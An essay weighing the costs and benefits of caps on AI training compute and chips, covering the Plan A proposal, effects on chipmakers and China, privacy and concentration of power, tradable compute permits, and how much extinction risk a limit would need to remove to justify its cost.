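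Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now, leaving out everyone whom extinction would prevent from being born. Haggstrom is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he is 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls such a case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Arguments like this depend mostly on hopes for medicine. In a set of slides, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asks what one-time risk of extinction people should accept for much faster growth. Someone who is not very averse to risk might accept 33 per cent. A more cautious person might accept 2 per cent or less, since people who are already rich gain little from consuming more. If AI also halves death rates, even a cautious person might accept about 25 per cent.

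About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence would have prevented all these deaths, delaying it by a year would save lives overall only if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would have prevented a tenth of them, a reduction of about 0.08 points would be enough.

A ceiling on training compute would still allow some medical AI. AlphaFold, the protein model, took far less compute than MIRI's ceiling allows, and the draft treaty could exempt larger medical systems. The ceiling would mainly delay AI systems that can do scientific research across many fields. A cap on chips would also make AlphaFold's successors more expensive to train and run.

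### Chipmakers and the countries outside

Losing the Chinese market now costs Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, relatively little. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China after selling $2.4 billion of them in a quarter, about 2 per cent of its revenue of $115.8 billion.

A worldwide cap would cost far more. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue had risen by 110 per cent in a year, to $107.6 billion. Holding sales at the previous year's level would have cost the company about $56 billion that quarter, although shortages would have raised prices and offset some of the loss.

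Chip controls also encourage China to replace American products. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), the analyst Chen Jing says that Chinese chips can already handle much of the work of running finished models. Existing Nvidia chips could support Chinese companies' current operations for another six to twelve months. Training the next generation of models is harder because thousands of chips must work together reliably for months. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in making the controls look futile, so its admission that training is harder is more credible than its optimistic claims.

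Once Chinese developers have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips, they have less reason to return to Nvidia, so Washington has less leverage from withholding American chips. But export controls are only one reason for the switch. Lawfare reports that after the United States approved sales of the H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, to increase demand for Chinese chips. China would therefore probably replace many American chips even if Washington allowed their sale freely.

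If only one country limited computing power, it could also lose its lead in AI. A RAND model compares rival blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. In some simulations the rivals converge, and in others the gap grows until the trailing bloc cannot catch up, sometimes because widespread use of AI funds further investment. A country that limited only its training runs would fall behind in how advanced its AI is, while one that capped its chips could fall behind on all three measures.

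Whether rivals would join depends on how they see the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between racing and pausing. Both pause out of self-interest if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. The leading state may also pause alone, but this can tempt the other to overtake it. When the two are nearly level, both may race because each fears the other will win, even if they expect the race to end in ruin.

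China may not think it is behind. A critic of the AI Futures Project points out that China leads in electricity, batteries and industrial robots, which could matter more than an eight-month lag in AI models. The same critic worries about Plan A's threat to destroy data centres. If China's economy relied less on AI chips than America's, China might gain from carrying out the threat for reasons unrelated to safety.

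### Uranium and Xanax

Supporters of chip controls often compare chips to uranium. The blogger thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thinks the comparison hides how much the controls would restrict freedom. Large quantities of uranium are useful for making bombs and electricity and little else, so inspectors can follow the fuel to a power station and ignore everybody who uses the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, so inspectors who want to stop dangerous uses have to look at what users are doing.

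The blogger thedavidsj, an expert on AI workloads who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to identify only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private. The blogger concludes that there is probably none, but that some export controls and customer checks are still justifiable.

This objection is stronger against limits on running models than against a ceiling on training. Under a training ceiling, inspectors would check data centres for very large training runs without monitoring someone who asks a finished model for a recipe, much as they could inspect a power station without monitoring its customers. This works only if inspectors can tell training from inference without reading users' data, and the tools for doing that are not ready.

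Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, prefers to compare limits on computing power to the regulation of controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The manufacturers and the pharmacies that buy from them register with the government and accept inspections. Plan A would treat chip factories, their customers and data centres much the same way. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14, and nobody thinks its regulation has created a police state. Alexander, a psychiatrist, admits that the system exasperates doctors and patients with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages.

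Alexander guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by "a few percent". The price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 per cent a year, so a 3 per cent increase would set buyers back by one month. His guess is reasonable for the cost of paperwork and inspections, but it leaves out the effect of Plan A's restrictions on supply. If a 10 per cent price rise reduces purchases by about 5 per cent, cutting the supply of chips by 20 per cent would raise their price by roughly 56 per cent, equal to fifteen months of normal price falls.

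The medicine comparison also partly supports thedavidsj's position. Pharmacies record every sale of these drugs in a database that any doctor in the state can read, so regulators monitor individual users. A prescription is also for one patient and one purpose, while a rented chip can switch from translating a novel to attacking a bank in seconds. Both comparisons apply best to a register of who owns chips and offer little guidance on how to control what people do with them.

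### Who could read the conversations

Plan A would go beyond a register. According to the critic of the AI Futures Project, it would move nearly all AI use into data centres where governments could tap the optical cables and read the traffic. The plan includes a promise that companies would not keep consumers' conversations, but the promise applies in full to only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A weaker, probabilistic version would cover another 100 million, and up to 100 billion would have no such protection.

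The fully private share is about a millionth of the total, but 100,000 H100s running a 70-billion-parameter model could still generate about 3,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth. That is enough for ordinary questions to a small model, but far too little for a company whose agents run all day or a political party planning a campaign with the best available model.

Alexander answers that AI companies already monitor users' conversations, and that OpenAI staff have debated whether to report a user to the authorities, so Plan A's promise would improve on what many consumers have now. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a dissatisfied customer can now change companies or run a model at home. Neither option would help much if every large data centre had to give the government access. The critic also objects that the plan has elaborate measures to keep countries from leaving the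 agreement but nothing comparable to make them respect privacy.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work acceptably if it allowed much more private computing, and that surveillance could be worse without the plan because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI. If the first claim is right, the plan's limits on private computing are far stricter than necessary.

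### Who would hold the permitted compute

Whoever runs chip controls would have great power, and thedavidsj fears that a government could use that power to make its rule permanent. The resulting society might involve so much suffering that it would be worse than extinction. On this view, limiting computing power replaces one existential risk with another, which is especially bad while democracies are weakening.

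Alexander thinks an unrestricted race would also probably concentrate power, leaving one company or its government in control of most of the economy. Plan A tries to avoid this by holding the leaders to a common limit while others catch up. Plan A projects that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leading one.

A reader of the exchange with the AI Futures Project argued that any plan to limit AI and spread power has a nearly identical version in which the governments in charge keep the power, and that those governments would prefer that version. An informed public might prevent the switch, but the reader was pessimistic about that. The objection is weaker against a simple cap on the size of training runs, because officials who only measure that size have less power to abuse.

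The proposed ban on new open-weight models shows how such a switch could happen. Open-weight models let people keep their conversations on their own machines, small companies adapt a model without permission, and academics examine its parameters. Under the ban, existing open-weight models would gradually become outdated. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban but skip Plan A's rule that companies must publish their research.

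Rising training costs might end such releases anyway, which lowers the expected harm from a ban but is no reason to impose one early. The Plan A author who replied to the critic said the plan would still work without the ban.

### Who pays

The burden falls on different people depending on what governments limit:

| Group | Ceiling on frontier training | Cap on all AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | Can't sell better models, but can keep selling current ones | Pay more, though they can outbid most others |
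| Small developers | Wait longer for better models to build on | Pay higher rents from smaller budgets |
| Researchers | Lose new frontier models to study; most small experiments continue | Run fewer experiments unless governments reserve chips for them |
| Consumers | Get improvements later; may get cheaper service at first | Pay more for AI services, and for graphics cards if the cap includes them |
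| Poorer countries | Get the benefits of new models later | Lose out to richer buyers unless an agreement reserves a share |

Plan A would give middle powers a share of compute in return for joining. Countries too poor to build a data centre might not benefit, because they would still have to buy AI services from abroad.

Present and future customers share the burden of a cap on research compute. Gan's economic model measures this burden in lost services. Under its main policy, compute moves from customers to safety research, and customers lose the equivalent of 2.1 months of service over an 18-month period of rapid progress. If the compute comes from capabilities research instead, customers lose services later, because better models arrive later and chips stay in research for longer.

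In the baseline case of Gan's model, taking chips from customers costs less than taking them from research, but the reverse is true once research uses more than about 64 per cent of a company's compute. In one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. For that company, taking chips from capabilities research, as Larsen and Dean propose, would cost less under the model.

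### Sharing a cap with tradable permits

Under cap-and-trade, the permits add up to a fixed total, and a company that can easily use less compute sells its spare ones to a company that can't. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, describe two ways to hand out permits without charge:

- **By past use:** permits = a reduction factor × the company's earlier use.
- **By benchmark:** permits = the company's output × a standard for efficient production × an adjustment for its circumstances.

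They prefer the benchmark because giving every company the same number of permits would force OpenAI to turn away users. They would not charge for permits because charging might lead companies to move to countries without a cap, which they call "AI leakage".

In their model, a company's error falls as it uses more operations *x*, in proportion to 1 ÷ *x*ᵏ. Each operation costs *a* to run, and a permit for it costs *b*. The company does best by choosing

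*x* = (*k* ÷ (*a* + *b*))^(1 ÷ (*k* + 1))

With *k* = 1, a permit price three times the running cost halves the company's use.

Bornstein and Bedi's scheme is meant to save energy and help smaller companies, so it would need large changes to work as a safety measure. It covers the electricity used to run models but not to train them. A company that halved the electricity needed for each operation could do twice as many operations with the same permits. The total isn't fixed either, since a company's permits increase with its output. A safety cap would have to set a total in chips or operations, with a separate limit on the size of training runs, because otherwise one company could buy enough permits for a very large run.

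How a government distributes computing permits decides who gets the money they are worth. Suppose it caps a country's AI chips at 800,000, all in constant use, and one company has 80 per cent of them. If scarcity makes a permit to run one chip worth $1 an hour, all the permits are worth about $7 billion a year. Free permits based on past use would give the large company $5.6 billion of that. An auction would raise the full $7 billion for the public, which is how Plan A would fund its dividend to citizens.

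Free permits could help a university with 1,000 chips, which could sell its permits for almost $9 million a year, but it would then have to stop using the chips. Small organisations might end up richer but do less research, leaving the largest companies with a larger share of the remaining research.

### How much risk a limit has to remove

If a limit costs *C* a year and a catastrophe would cost *V*, the limit breaks even when it lowers that year's chance of catastrophe by *C* ÷ *V*.

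*V* is difficult to estimate. *The Loss of Control Playbook* cites the legal scholar Richard Posner's estimate that human extinction would cost $600 trillion, and puts world GDP in 2025 at $111.3 trillion. Posner's figure comes to only about $75,000 a person. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

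| Cost of the limit | Reduction needed, with extinction valued at $600 trillion | Reduction needed in the US, at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of GDP | 0.02 percentage points | 0.0009 points |
| 1% of GDP | 0.19 points | 0.009 points |
| 5% of GDP | 0.93 points | 0.04 points |
| 60% of GDP, Sytsma's median for a one-year delay | 11 points | 0.5 points |

A register of chips that cost 0.1 per cent of GDP would be worth its cost if it prevented a 1-in-5,000 chance of extinction, even at the lower valuation of a life. A long delay is harder to justify. At the lower valuation, it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, which is impossible if the chance that year is only 10 per cent. At $10 million a life, it would have to remove only a twentieth of that risk.

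Actual behaviour suggests a value between the two. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP when it faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Even if this had prevented the entire risk, Americans would have paid about $1.1 million for each expected death avoided.

Jones also considers how well the spending works. In a simplified version of the model, the best share of GDP to spend, *s*, follows from

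*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

If 1 per cent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent, the risk is 1 per cent, and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, then optimal spending is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent of consumption. In Jones's simulations, it is usually worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, and the average optimum is more than 8 per cent, without counting future generations. When the risk is low and spending barely reduces it, the optimum is zero.

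The required reductions are larger for misuse because most plausible attacks would kill far fewer people. For a pandemic that killed 1 per cent of the population, they would have to be a hundred times as large as those in the table. A limit costing 1 per cent of GDP would need to lower the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 19 percentage points at the lower valuation, or 0.85 points at the higher one.

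The calculation also has to include the years in which a limit no longer works. At the lower valuation, a limit that costs 1 per cent of GDP a year for ten years must achieve a total reduction of about 1.9 points to justify its cost. If better methods made the limit useless after four years and governments kept it for all ten, it would have to achieve a reduction of almost half a point in each of the first four years.
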